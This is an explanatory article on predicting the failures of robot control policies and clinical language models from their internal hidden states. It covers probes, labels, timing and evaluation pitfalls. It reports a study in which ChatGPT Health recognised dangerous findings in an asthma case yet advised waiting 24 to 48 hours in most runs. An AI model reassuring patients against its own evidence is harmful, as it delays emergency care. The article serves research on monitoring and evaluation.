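# Predicting failures from a model's internal states before it acts, in robots and clinical decision support

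## What the predictors read and what they are asked to predict

Failure prediction from internal states is a way of monitoring a neural network while it works. The network computes thousands of intermediate numbers to produce each output, and engineers can train a second, much smaller model to estimate from those numbers whether the output will turn out badly. Researchers first tried this on language models and, from 2025, on models that control robot arms. The method is attractive because the intermediate numbers exist before the arm moves or the patient reads the advice.

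*SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for robots, plots the network's internal numbers from many attempts as points on a flat map. The points from failing attempts cluster in one region, the "failure zone", even when the tasks differ. In one simulated attempt, a robot drops a pot halfway through the task. The attempt stays outside the zone while the work goes normally and enters it when the robot drops the pot. A map like this can't show whether the attempt enters the zone early enough for anyone to save the pot.

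The medical case involves ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers. In January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it written cases and asked how urgently each patient should seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). One patient was a 36-year-old with asthma, still wheezing after twelve hours and four uses of a rescue inhaler. The right answer was the emergency department, but in 28 of 32 runs the assistant recommended less urgent care. The replies printed in the paper recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and one of them described the patient's state as "unstable". *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai hospital's own account of the study, reports that the assistant often named the dangerous findings and reassured the patient anyway.

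That result comes from one product at one time. The same assistant made no mistakes in 128 runs of textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. The answer format also matters a great deal. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six other models on the four vignettes behind the headline figure and measured 17% under-triage with the original answer format and 50% with free text, where every "miss" was advice to see someone the same day. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the public web page and had no access to the model's internals, so their asthma patient is a good example of what a predictor would have to catch but doesn't show that one could.

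### Layers, hidden states and action chunks

Most language models and most robot policies of this kind are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms the result. Both steps add to the list and leave the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write this as

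h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the list after that layer's attention step. A **hidden state** is one such list, for one token at one layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the small open model that Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, studied on clinical messages, each hidden state holds 3,584 numbers and there are 28 layers of them.

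After its last layer, a language model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. A **vision-language-action policy** (VLA) has a similar core, but it takes in camera images, a written instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints, and a component at the end turns hidden states into movements. Many VLAs begin as ordinary image-and-text models. For example, *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) studies π0.5, a VLA built on Google's PaliGemma.

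A VLA outputs an **action chunk**, a short sequence of H movements. The robot carries out the first H′ of them before the policy receives new images and plans again. With H = 10 and H′ = 5, the robot uses only half of each chunk. A **rollout** is one attempt at the task, from start to success, failure or timeout. It yields a set of hidden states at every planning step, but only one label at the end, which records whether the robot failed. For a language model, the equivalent of a rollout is one question and its answer.

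*SAFE* reported that VLAs at the time had success rates of 80 to 90% on tasks they were trained on and 30 to 60% on unfamiliar ones, which leaves many failures to predict.

### From a hidden state to a failure score

A **probe** is the small model that takes the hidden state as input. The simplest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

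p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an invented example, the hidden state is h = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), the weights are w = (1.5, −2.0, 0.5) and b = −2.0. The products are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6, which sum to 2.8. Adding b gives 0.8, so the score is sigmoid(0.8), or about 0.69. A different moment might give h = (0.2, 0.4, 1.0). The products then sum to 0, adding b gives −2.0, and the score is about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first moment triggers an alarm.

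To learn the weights, someone runs the robot or the language model many times, stores the hidden states, labels each run as a success or a failure, and lets an optimiser adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels as well as they can. The large model stays frozen. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, point out that a **failure score** need not be a probability, even though it looks like one. It only has to be higher when failure is more likely, because a threshold then turns the score into a prediction of success or failure. Conformal calibration is one way to choose that threshold.

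### What an alarm can get right and wrong

Suppose a predictor watches 200 rollouts, of which 40 fail. The counts here are invented.

| | Rollout fails | Rollout succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | 30 hits | 16 false alarms |
| No alarm in time | 10 missed failures | 144 correct silences |

An alarm that sounds after the pot has hit the floor counts as a missed failure and goes in the bottom row. **Sensitivity** is the share of failures that the predictor caught, 30 of 40, or 75%. **Precision** is the share of alarms in the top row that were right, 30 of 46, or 65%. Precision depends heavily on how common failure is. If only 20 rollouts in 1,000 failed, a predictor with the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms (16 in 160 successes, or 10%) would produce 15 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about seven alarms in eight would be wrong.

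Most papers first report **AUROC**, which doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. If three failures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5.

A predictor can have a high AUROC and still miss many failures, as the triage cases show. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused these cases and asked several models to state the probability that each patient needed emergency care, without examining hidden states. Every model ranked the cases well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, including GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only about 48% of the clear emergencies,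 while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital needlessly. Three newer models caught 94 to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%. The paper attributes most of the gap to the different thresholds the systems in effect used, but not all of it, because ChatGPT Health did somewhat worse than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would allow at the same threshold.

### Why failure might show inside first

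The network computes its output from its hidden states, so anything in the network that leads to a bad grasp must be present in those states before the output is produced. The output leaves out much of this information. An action chunk is a few dozen numbers and a triage verdict is one of four letters, while the hidden states behind them contain many thousands of numbers. Basu and colleagues probed Qwen's hidden states and could tell hazardous patient messages from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98, while Qwen's written answers flagged only 45 to 73% of the hazards, depending on the scoring method.

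The predictors probably rely partly on the model's uncertainty. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) trained a probe to predict when a classifier would be wrong, and found that the classifier's output probabilities were more concentrated on one option when the probe predicted a correct answer. This helps explain the probe's success but also makes it less impressive, because anyone can read output probabilities without examining the model's internal states.

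A probe's score can also reflect task difficulty. A probe that has learned only that pots are hard will give good and bad attempts at the pot the same score, yet it may still achieve a respectable AUROC on a mixture of easy and hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) guards against this in language-model agents by keeping all runs of a task on the same side of the train-test split, and by comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far. The hidden state can't contain a warning of a failure whose cause is missing from the model's inputs, such as a wet handle that no camera shows.

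Barez and colleagues stress that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may have learned something that only correlates with failure in the training data. *Causality $\neq$ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates this gap in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but swapping those tokens for others no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch in a language model, where the features best aligned with a true-or-false probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

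A probe used only as an alarm may not need to read a signal that causes the failure, and Barez and colleagues accept detection as a proper use of probes for much the same reason. Causation matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to repair the behaviour by altering the hidden state along the probe's direction. It also matters when conditions change, because a coincidence that held in one kitchen or hospital may not hold in the next. Hewitt and Liang propose an easy check, which is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to memorise.

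### How the idea reached robots

Probes began in linguistics, where researchers in the 2010s used them to check whether a network's layers encoded grammar. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) catalogued the method's weaknesses before anyone applied it to robots. Work on language models then turned to predicting errors. According to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), Kadavath and colleagues trained a model in 2022 to predict whether it knew an answer, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell used hidden states to separate true statements from false ones with 71 to 83% accuracy. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that simple true and false statements fall into a linear arrangement, which is why a probe as simple as a weighted sum can work. By 2024 Ji and colleagues were estimating the risk of a made-up answer from the question alone, and work in 2025 and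 2026 extended such early predictions to trivia, mathematics and code. *SAFE* applied the approach to VLAs in June 2025, citing the language-model work it followed, and by November 2026 Podolinsky and colleagues were training probes specifically on the stretch of a rollout before the failure.

The most careful study of early readings in language models is *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026). They had models answer mathematics and programming problems several times each, then trained linear probes on hidden states taken after the problem and before the first word of the answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe predicted success on mathematics with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on which words occur in the question and 0.61 for one based on the question's length alone. In other cases the probe's advantage shrank or vanished. On programming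 problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word-based baseline reached 0.83 and the probe 0.81.

Longer reasoning made prediction harder. As GPT-OSS-20B went from its low to its high reasoning setting, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 87% to 92%, while the linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The exact size of that drop is unreliable because the average includes a set of only 30 problems, of which the model at its high setting failed two. But on a separate set of nearly 3,000 competition problems, the correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's actual success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. Prediction gets harder because a reading taken before the reasoning starts can't include what the reasoning turns up. A nonlinear probe recovered part of the loss in the first test (AUROC 0.76) but did far worse in the second. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not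 try readings during the answer or apply a probe trained on mathematics to code.

### Signal, timing and benefit

These results all bear on whether there is any signal, meaning that the probe scores failures higher than successes on tasks it has not seen and separates the two better than a simple baseline does. AUROC is a reasonable measure of that separation.

A probe can have an excellent AUROC even if it recognises a failure only after it has happened, such as when a pot is already on the floor. Podolinsky and colleagues define the detection time as the first moment when the score reaches the threshold, and the failure time as the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone has to step in. A warning is useful only if the detection time is no later than the failure time. They complain, with some justification, that most earlier work on VLAs never measured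 whether warnings came in time.

Even a timely alarm may not improve outcomes. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose which model received each problem, and matched the best single model's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark at about 70% lower cost. A wrong choice there wastes only a little money. A robot that stops while holding a full pot may still spill it, and a nurse who has dismissed many false alarms may also dismiss a real one. The test in those settings is whether fewer pots fall and fewer patients wait than without a predictor.

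## Defining failure and the last moment at which a warning helps

Whether a warning comes in time depends on what counts as a failure and when the failure happens. Developers have to define both before training a probe, because the probe will pick up whatever in the hidden states correlates with its label, wanted or not.

### What a probe learns from its label

The easiest label to collect for a robot is the outcome of the whole rollout. A simulator supplies it automatically, and a person watching a real robot only has to record success or failure once per attempt. *SAFE* uses this label, so every planning step of a failed rollout counts as failure, including the first, when the arm has barely moved. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) object in *FailureSpot* that this mislabels the normal behaviour before the mistake. They went frame by frame through 500 simulated rollouts for each of three policies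 and marked when the robot first clearly strayed from its task and when it recovered, if it did. They then tested predictors against these marks on unfamiliar tasks. For the policy π0, a predictor built like *SAFE*'s distinguished failing moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, and their own reached 0.91.

Better labels explain only part of that gain. Ma and colleagues first trained their predictor on rough labels computed from the planned movements, then on hand-made labels for a small set of rollouts where its predictions were least certain. A plain predictor trained only on the same number of hand-labelled rollouts scored 0.62, well below the one trained with crude labels on every rollout. On OpenVLA, another of the three policies, the full method did no better than *SAFE*'s.

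Results with the rough labels also show how much a probe depends on its training labels. The rough labels rise when successive action chunks are inconsistent and when movements are large. A predictor trained only on these labels scored 0.73 on π0-FAST, a policy that often fails by swinging its arm about. It scored 0.31 on π0, which often fails by repeating a grasp that doesn't work, so it mostly ranked normal moments above failing ones.

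A whole-rollout label also lets a probe predict failure from the difficulty of the task rather than from how the attempt is going. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of robot failure monitors, scored each of 500 rollouts released with *SAFE* only by its task and got an AUROC of 0.84. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) keeps the whole-rollout label but trains its probe on only the first 30% of each rollout, where the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.76. This stops the probe from learning what a failed attempt looks like at the end, but it can still learn which tasks are hard.

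A more precise label marks a step as positive if a failure event follows within K steps:

y_t = 1 if 0 ≤ τ − t ≤ K, and 0 otherwise

where t is the current step and τ is the step of the failure. If the robot drops a can at step 200 and K is 15, steps 185 to 200 are positive. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, use a label of this kind, with simple unaudited rules to find τ. The cost lies in finding τ for every failed rollout. Some failures have no such event, because the robot works sensibly but too slowly until time runs out. The choice of K also limits how early a warning can be, since a perfectly correct alarm at step 150 counts as an error.

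For language models, the failure label usually marks an answer as wrong. In mathematics, an answer key makes labelling almost effortless. In medicine, a clinician has to judge each answer or another model has to grade it against written criteria, and the result can depend heavily on the answer format, as it did with the triage cases. The labels describe the model's behaviour, so someone has to collect them again for each new version. Unless graders record severity separately, keeping a patient with a dangerous asthma attack at home gets the same label as sending a patient with a mild cold to hospital.

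The label "patient in danger" describes the case rather than the model, so clinicians can assign it once and reuse it for every model. Basu and colleagues' probe of Qwen uses this label, so it recognises dangerous messages but not when Qwen is about to mishandle one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' triage results show how much detecting danger to a patient can differ from predicting an error by the assistant. Over the 32 runs of the asthma case and the 128 runs of textbook emergencies, a perfect danger detector would have raised 160 alarms, only 28 of them before an error. It would also have raised no alarm when the assistant sent a healthy person to hospital. A danger score can still help to catch errors if a second rule raises an alarm when the score is high and the assistant advises waiting, but that rule can only be applied once the advice exists.

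### Marking the moment of failure

There is no agreed moment of failure to use when labeling the time a robot failed. For *SAFE*, people watched recordings of failed rollouts and marked when they would have taken over. This is easy when the robot breaks something, but harder when it freezes or misses a grasp, because it may start moving again or succeed on its next try. In such cases, the annotators placed the mark a few seconds after the robot got stuck, or after several failed grasps. Late marks make a predictor look better, because an alarm raised when the robot is already stuck can still count as coming before the failure.

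More recent work uses models that can interpret video to find when a failure occurs. Podolinsky and colleagues run Gemini 3.5 Flash in three passes. The first uses the whole video to find the type of failure and a rough time, the second uses a slowed clip to pick a single frame, and the third describes the timeline. The instructions in *FailPatch* (2026) specify the earliest visible wrong action and explicitly exclude the moment when failure becomes irreversible. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead instructs GPT-5.2 to find the first frame with an irreversible mistake or clearly unrecoverable behaviour.

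Suppose a robot grips a pot off-centre and lifts it, and the pot slips and falls off the table. The failure begins with the grip under the *FailPatch* instructions, and probably with the slip under the *Hide-and-Seek* instructions. An alarm during the lift is late by the first standard and early by the second, so warning times from papers that use different standards are not comparable. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) treats the failure as an interval, from the first visible deviation until the result has settled.

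Annotators need to mark successful rollouts too. The annotators for *SAFE* skipped them, though they noted that these rollouts may also show subtle signs of failure. Ma and colleagues marked mistakes from which the robot recovered. Without such marks, an alarm on a near miss counts as a false alarm, even though a person standing beside the robot might have wanted the warning.

### Before the next movement, the visible error or the point of no return

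When a paper describes a warning as coming "before the robot acts", it may only mean before the next movement. Every probe on hidden states can give a warning before the next movement, or before the next word of an answer. Ma and colleagues call such detectors "proactive", but the warning can still come after the failure, for example when the robot has already dropped a pot. In two of *SAFE*'s examples on a real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or after the object had slipped out of the gripper. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) more carefully describes its own monitor, Sentinel, as detecting failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

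A stricter deadline is the first visible error. *SAFE* compared its alarms with the human marks and found that, with π0-FAST in simulation, it could predict 40% of the failures after the first time step. Almost nothing has happened by then, so the score must come mainly from the scene and the instruction. Such a score may be useful for deciding whether to start the task, but it isn't evidence that the probe detects an attempt going wrong.

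A warning can save an attempt only if it comes before the point of no return, which can pass well before anything looks wrong. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) located the last moment from which a simulated robot could still recover. When the robot later dropped an object, that moment came a median of 34 steps before the drop. In the median case, an alarm 20 steps before the drop would have come before the visible error but too late for the robot to recover. The median is based on at most 14 failures. A visible error can also occur while recovery is still possible, as when a robot fumbles a grasp and then completes the task.

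### Finding the point of no return by replaying a simulator

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, compared the timing of warnings with an estimated point of no return. They tested OpenVLA, an open VLA with seven billion parameters, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks such as putting two moka pots on a stove. They ran each task from 50 fixed starting positions, for a total of 500 rollouts. The robot succeeded in 51.6% of rollouts, with success rates ranging from 12% on the hardest task to 80% on the easiest. Every failure ran to the limit of 520 steps. They held out 95 rollouts for testing, 51 failures and 44 successes.

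Their predictor averages the hidden states at layer 0, the start of the network, over the image tokens and the last 40 steps. One version uses these averages directly. The other first uses a sparse autoencoder to convert each hidden state into 2,048 features, of which only 64 are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a hidden state from a few active features, in the hope that people can interpret each feature separately. A linear probe then estimates the chance of failure. The two versions had nearly the same AUROC over all held-out frames, 0.80 and 0.81.

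To find out whether a failing robot could still have succeeded, Rogers and colleagues restored the simulator to a saved moment and ran the policy from there four times. The policy normally picks its most probable action, which would have replayed the same failure, so they sampled actions from its probabilities instead. The recoverability of a moment is the share of the four continuations that succeed. They measured it at 838 moments in the 51 held-out failures, clustered around the alarms and around sudden jumps in the failure score. The point of no return is the earliest tested moment after which recoverability stays at or below 0.1, which with four continuations means that none succeed.

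Before this point, the version with sparse features separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79), and the direct version with 0.65 (0.57 to 0.74). The comparison includes only 25 failures, because Rogers and colleagues left out failures whose point of no return they couldn't bracket or that came after step 420. The intervals overlap too much to say that the sparse features are better.

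The alarm went off when the score passed a threshold twice in a row. Lead time here is the median number of steps from the alarm to the point of no return, counting only failures where the alarm came in time.

| Threshold | False alarms among successes | Failures warned in time | Failures not warned in time | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 12% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 45% | 160 steps |
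| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 67% | 70 steps |

None of these settings is satisfactory. At 0.5, the predictor catches most failures early but also interrupts nearly two successes in three. Since this robot fails about half the time, roughly 56% of the timely alarms would be correct, compared with 48% for alarms raised at random. At 0.9, the predictor still interrupts one success in seven and misses two failures in three. The test included 44 successes, so each one changes the false-alarm rate by more than two percentage points.

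There is good reason to suspect that the probe detects the scene more than the policy's difficulties. Layer 0 has done very little processing, and the average covers only image tokens. All ten tasks appear in both the training and the test rollouts, so recognising the task helps to predict failure. Rogers and colleagues' per-task success rates imply that a score based only on the task's name has an AUROC of 0.70 over the 500 rollouts. The 0.71 comes from a different set of rollouts, so the match is only suggestive.

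The results for individual features support the same conclusion. For three of the four features most strongly linked to failure, the 30 rollouts with the highest activation all came from the task with the two moka pots, and 29 of the 30 failed. But the robot fails 88% of the time on that task, so 30 random rollouts of it would include about 26 failures. The top rollouts for the fourth feature, number 480, came from four tasks, and the feature was most active when the robot stood almost still near the object it was supposed to move. Camera images would also show the robot standing still, and Rogers and colleagues did not compare their probe with a detector that uses only images.

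The point of no return is a rough estimate. A robot with a 30% chance of success from some moment will fail four times in a row 24% of the time, which makes that moment look hopeless. Rogers and colleagues also note that continuations that start late can fail just because time runs out. With fewer than 100 steps left, 0.2% succeeded. They add that random action choice changes the robot's behaviour. In one rollout the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave, and the random version sometimes shook it free. In other phases the random version dropped objects more often than the original policy did. They also found that 83% of the sudden jumps in the failure score came after recoverability had already collapsed, so a slow rise in the score is the more useful warning.

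The point of no return also depends on who or what controls the robot after the warning. Rogers and colleagues let the same policy continue, so a person or a better policy might have saved some of the attempts they counted as lost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. They called a moment recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate from there was at least 50%. Of 66 failures, only 14 contained a recoverable moment when the policy continued as before. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also run a short fixed routine before continuing (freeze, lower and open the gripper if it was closed, then back away). In the other 32, a warning could have helped only with a better response.

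The same experiments make late alarms harder to interpret. Under simple continuation, every real monitor tested raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the cases that had both an alarm and a recoverable moment. But an alarm at a random time would have been late for about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, because the chance to recover usually ends early. With π0.5, the other policy in the study, giving the robot a fresh time allowance after the alarm also shifted the last recoverable moment by a median of 30 steps.

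In some settings, physics determines more clearly when a warning comes too late. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that carry parts on a tray-like holder, where only friction keeps the parts in place. Its dataset records the latest time at which intervening can still prevent the failure, so researchers can check whether each warning came early enough to act on.

### Why timing to the end of the rollout flatters a detector

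Many studies measure lead time to the end of the rollout instead, because the end is easy to find. Suppose a robot passes the point of no return at step 250, the alarm comes at step 300, and the simulator stops at step 520. The lead time measured to the end is 220 steps, even though the alarm came 50 steps too late. A longer time limit would increase that lead time without making the alarm any more useful.

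A rollout's length also reveals its outcome, because LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds and lets failures run to the limit. A rollout still running near the limit is almost certainly a failure. *SAFE* notes that a detector could be perfect under these rules just by counting time, so for its main simulation results it cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues confirmed the problem on their own data, where the number of steps alone had an AUROC of 1.000. One of their monitors counts the steps since the arm last moved appreciably, and its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when they scored only an early part of each rollout.

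Li and colleagues compared FIPER, an existing failure monitor for robots, with a clock that uses no sensor data and raises an alarm when a rollout has lasted longer than successful ones usually do. They calibrated and scored both the same way, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures with an alarm and the share of successes without one. Guessing scores 0.5. On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. Among rollouts still running a quarter of the way through, FIPER scored 0.533 and the clock did no better than guessing. In a separate test with 816 new rollouts of another policy, changing only the rule for when a rollout stops raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965.

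Giving less credit to later alarms helps. On that kind of score, the clock did not significantly beat FIPER on any of five tasks. But the score still doesn't measure whether the alarm left time for a rescue.

Rogers and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by measuring lead time to the point of no return and, for the 0.71, by comparing failures with successes at matching times. Their alarm table is more vulnerable to it. They fit a separate probe for each time step, and nearly all the training examples late in a rollout are failures, so the predicted chance of failure can rise with elapsed time alone. Some of the alarms in the table may therefore reflect elapsed time more than anything in the hidden states.

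### The point of no return in a clinic

A warning about a clinical decision has several possible deadlines, and they differ in how much anyone can undo afterward. A doctor can cancel a signed order until a pharmacist or nurse acts on it. Nobody can take back a dose, although some drugs have an antidote. A hospital can telephone a patient it has sent home, but this helps only if someone notices the mistake and the patient answers. With a consumer assistant, there may be no recorded event to mark the deadline. An asthma patient might read the reply and stay at home, and a warning would then help only until the airways had narrowed too far for treatment to work in time.

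The replay method could locate the point of no return in a language model's answer, but not in a patient's illness. An engineer can give the model the same message, or the same half-written answer, many times and count how often the finished answer is wrong. The 32 runs of the asthma case are close to such an experiment. This could identify the word after which the answer is almost never right. Nobody can find the hour after which a patient almost never recovers in the same way, because that would require returning the patient to an earlier hour and changing the advice. A simulated patient can be replayed, but its point of no return depends on the rules its programmers chose.

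Doctors who review the records afterwards can estimate when treatment would still have worked, but they already know the outcome and can't observe what would have happened with different treatment. A time-stamped event, such as the signing of an order, the giving of a dose or the patient's discharge, is a more practical deadline, as long as the study states which one it used. A warning can still meet this deadline but come too late to help the patient. For example, someone with sepsis may have needed antibiotics hours before anyone signed the discharge papers.

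## Building a predictor from a robot policy's hidden states

After choosing a failure label and a deadline, a team still has to decide which hidden states the predictor will use and how to turn them into a score. The policy computes far more numbers than a small probe can handle. At each planning step, π0 produces a separate hidden state for every movement in the chunk, in every layer, and repeats this several times as it refines its plan. One of *SAFE*'s simulated tests had only 210 training rollouts, so a predictor that used all these states would mostly memorise the rollouts.

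### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the time span

*SAFE* uses the final layer, just before the policy converts hidden states into movements. Podolinsky and colleagues use the backbone, which processes images and text, rather than the separate network that generates movements. They take layer 18 in π0.5 and layer 16 in GR00T-N1.7, a policy from NVIDIA. The final layer presumably holds more information about the planned movement, and the backbone more about the scene and the instruction. This matters because a probe on scene information may only learn which tasks are hard. Neither paper compares layers systematically, so the choice is still largely based on habit.

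A layer produces one hidden state per token, but a probe needs a single list of numbers of fixed length. *SAFE* tries the first token, the last token, the average of all tokens, and the first and last joined, and keeps whichever works best on held-out rollouts of the training tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues average separately over the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then join the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also averages over short stretches of time. For π0, the best stretch was eight steps, the interval at which that policy replans.

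The predictor can score each moment separately or take the history into account. A gripper closing on air looks much like a normal grasp for an instant, and the failure becomes clear only at the third repetition. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compared a network that scores each moment alone with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory from step to step. The LSTM raised balanced accuracy from 0.77 to 0.84 for OpenVLA and from 0.74 to 0.89 for π0. However, a network with memory can also learn to count steps.

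### SAFE, a probe trained on successes and failures

The simpler version of *SAFE* passes the hidden state h_t through a two-layer network g (an MLP), applies the sigmoid function σ, and adds the result to a running total:

s_t = σ(g(h_1)) + σ(g(h_2)) + … + σ(g(h_t))

After t steps, the score s_t lies between 0 and t. The loss adds up t − s_t over all steps of a failed rollout and s_t over all steps of a successful one, so training pushes the score towards t in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones.

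Suppose the network outputs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 over three steps. The running totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4. If the rollout failed, the loss is 0.8 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 3.9, and if it succeeded, the loss is 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.4 = 2.1. The first output counts three times because it is part of all three totals, while the last counts once. This is a drawback because the first steps of a failed rollout are the least likely to show anything wrong. The total also never falls, even when the robot recovers. It climbs in normal rollouts too, so the alarm threshold has to rise with time. *SAFE* sets this threshold using functional conformal prediction.

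The other version feeds the hidden states to an LSTM, which outputs a score between 0 and 1 at each step. The loss at each step is −log(s_t) if the rollout failed and −log(1 − s_t) if it succeeded, so the loss is large when a score is confident and wrong. Both versions count the rarer outcome more heavily in the loss and penalize large network weights. Training takes less than a minute on one graphics processor, and the detector adds less than a millisecond to each planning step.

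The test splits the data by task as well as by rollout. On LIBERO-10, three of the ten tasks are "unseen", meaning none of their rollouts are used in training. The predictor trains on 60% of the rollouts from the other seven tasks. The remaining 40% are used both to choose settings and to measure performance on seen tasks, which slightly inflates the seen-task results. The procedure is run three times with different random splits.

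*SAFE* also tests detectors that simply store the hidden states from training. Their score is the current hidden state's distance to the stored successes minus its distance to the stored failures. Nearest-neighbour scoring averages the distances to the few closest stored examples. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the state lies from the mean of each stored set, scaled by that set's spread. The table gives AUROCs on unseen tasks.

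| Policy and test | *SAFE*, MLP | *SAFE*, LSTM | Nearest neighbours (cosine) | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0 (reimplementation), SimplerEnv | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Average of the four simulated tests | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

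Scores based on the probabilities of the policy's output tokens averaged only 0.54 to 0.62, though just two of the four policies tested in simulation produce them. The trained probes' lead over nearest neighbours is less certain. Most of it comes from SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates two real robot set-ups, where each split holds out a single task per robot. Without SimplerEnv, the MLP's average lead shrinks from four points to one. Results also vary a lot with the choice of unseen tasks. For π0, the standard deviation across splits was 12 points for the MLP and 17 for nearest neighbours.

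The real-robot results are much weaker. The team ran 13 tasks on a Franka arm and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The MLP reached 0.87 on seen tasks but only 0.64 on unseen ones. The map of hidden states from the real arm also has no "failure zone", as successes and failures are not visibly separated. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more diverse and their failures had less in common. This is plausible, because the clear zone in simulation corresponds largely to one kind of failure, π0-FAST's wild arm swings.

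Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, retrained the same detectors on 21 random splits. Their MLP result for unseen tasks on the real arm was also 0.64. But for π0-FAST in simulation they got 0.68, while *SAFE* reported 0.80, which is another reason not to give much weight to a difference of a few points.

### Changing what the probe learns from a failure

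Several 2026 detectors keep *SAFE*'s general design and change the training signal. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues borrow theirs from reinforcement learning. Instead of comparing every prediction with the final outcome, they compare each prediction with the next one, and only the last with the outcome. Here f_t is the predicted chance of success at step t, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The loss is

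(f_1 − f_2)² + (f_2 − f_3)² + … + (f_T − y)²

This is called temporal-difference training. For stability, the later prediction in each pair comes from a frozen copy of the network that they update only occasionally. If a failing rollout gets predictions of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.21. Comparing every prediction with the outcome would give 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.89, mostly because it penalizes high early predictions that may have been reasonable. With unlimited data, both methods would learn the policy's chance of success given what has happened so far. Rogers and colleagues estimated nearly the same quantity by replaying a simulator from saved moments, while temporal-difference training tries to learn it from ordinary rollouts.

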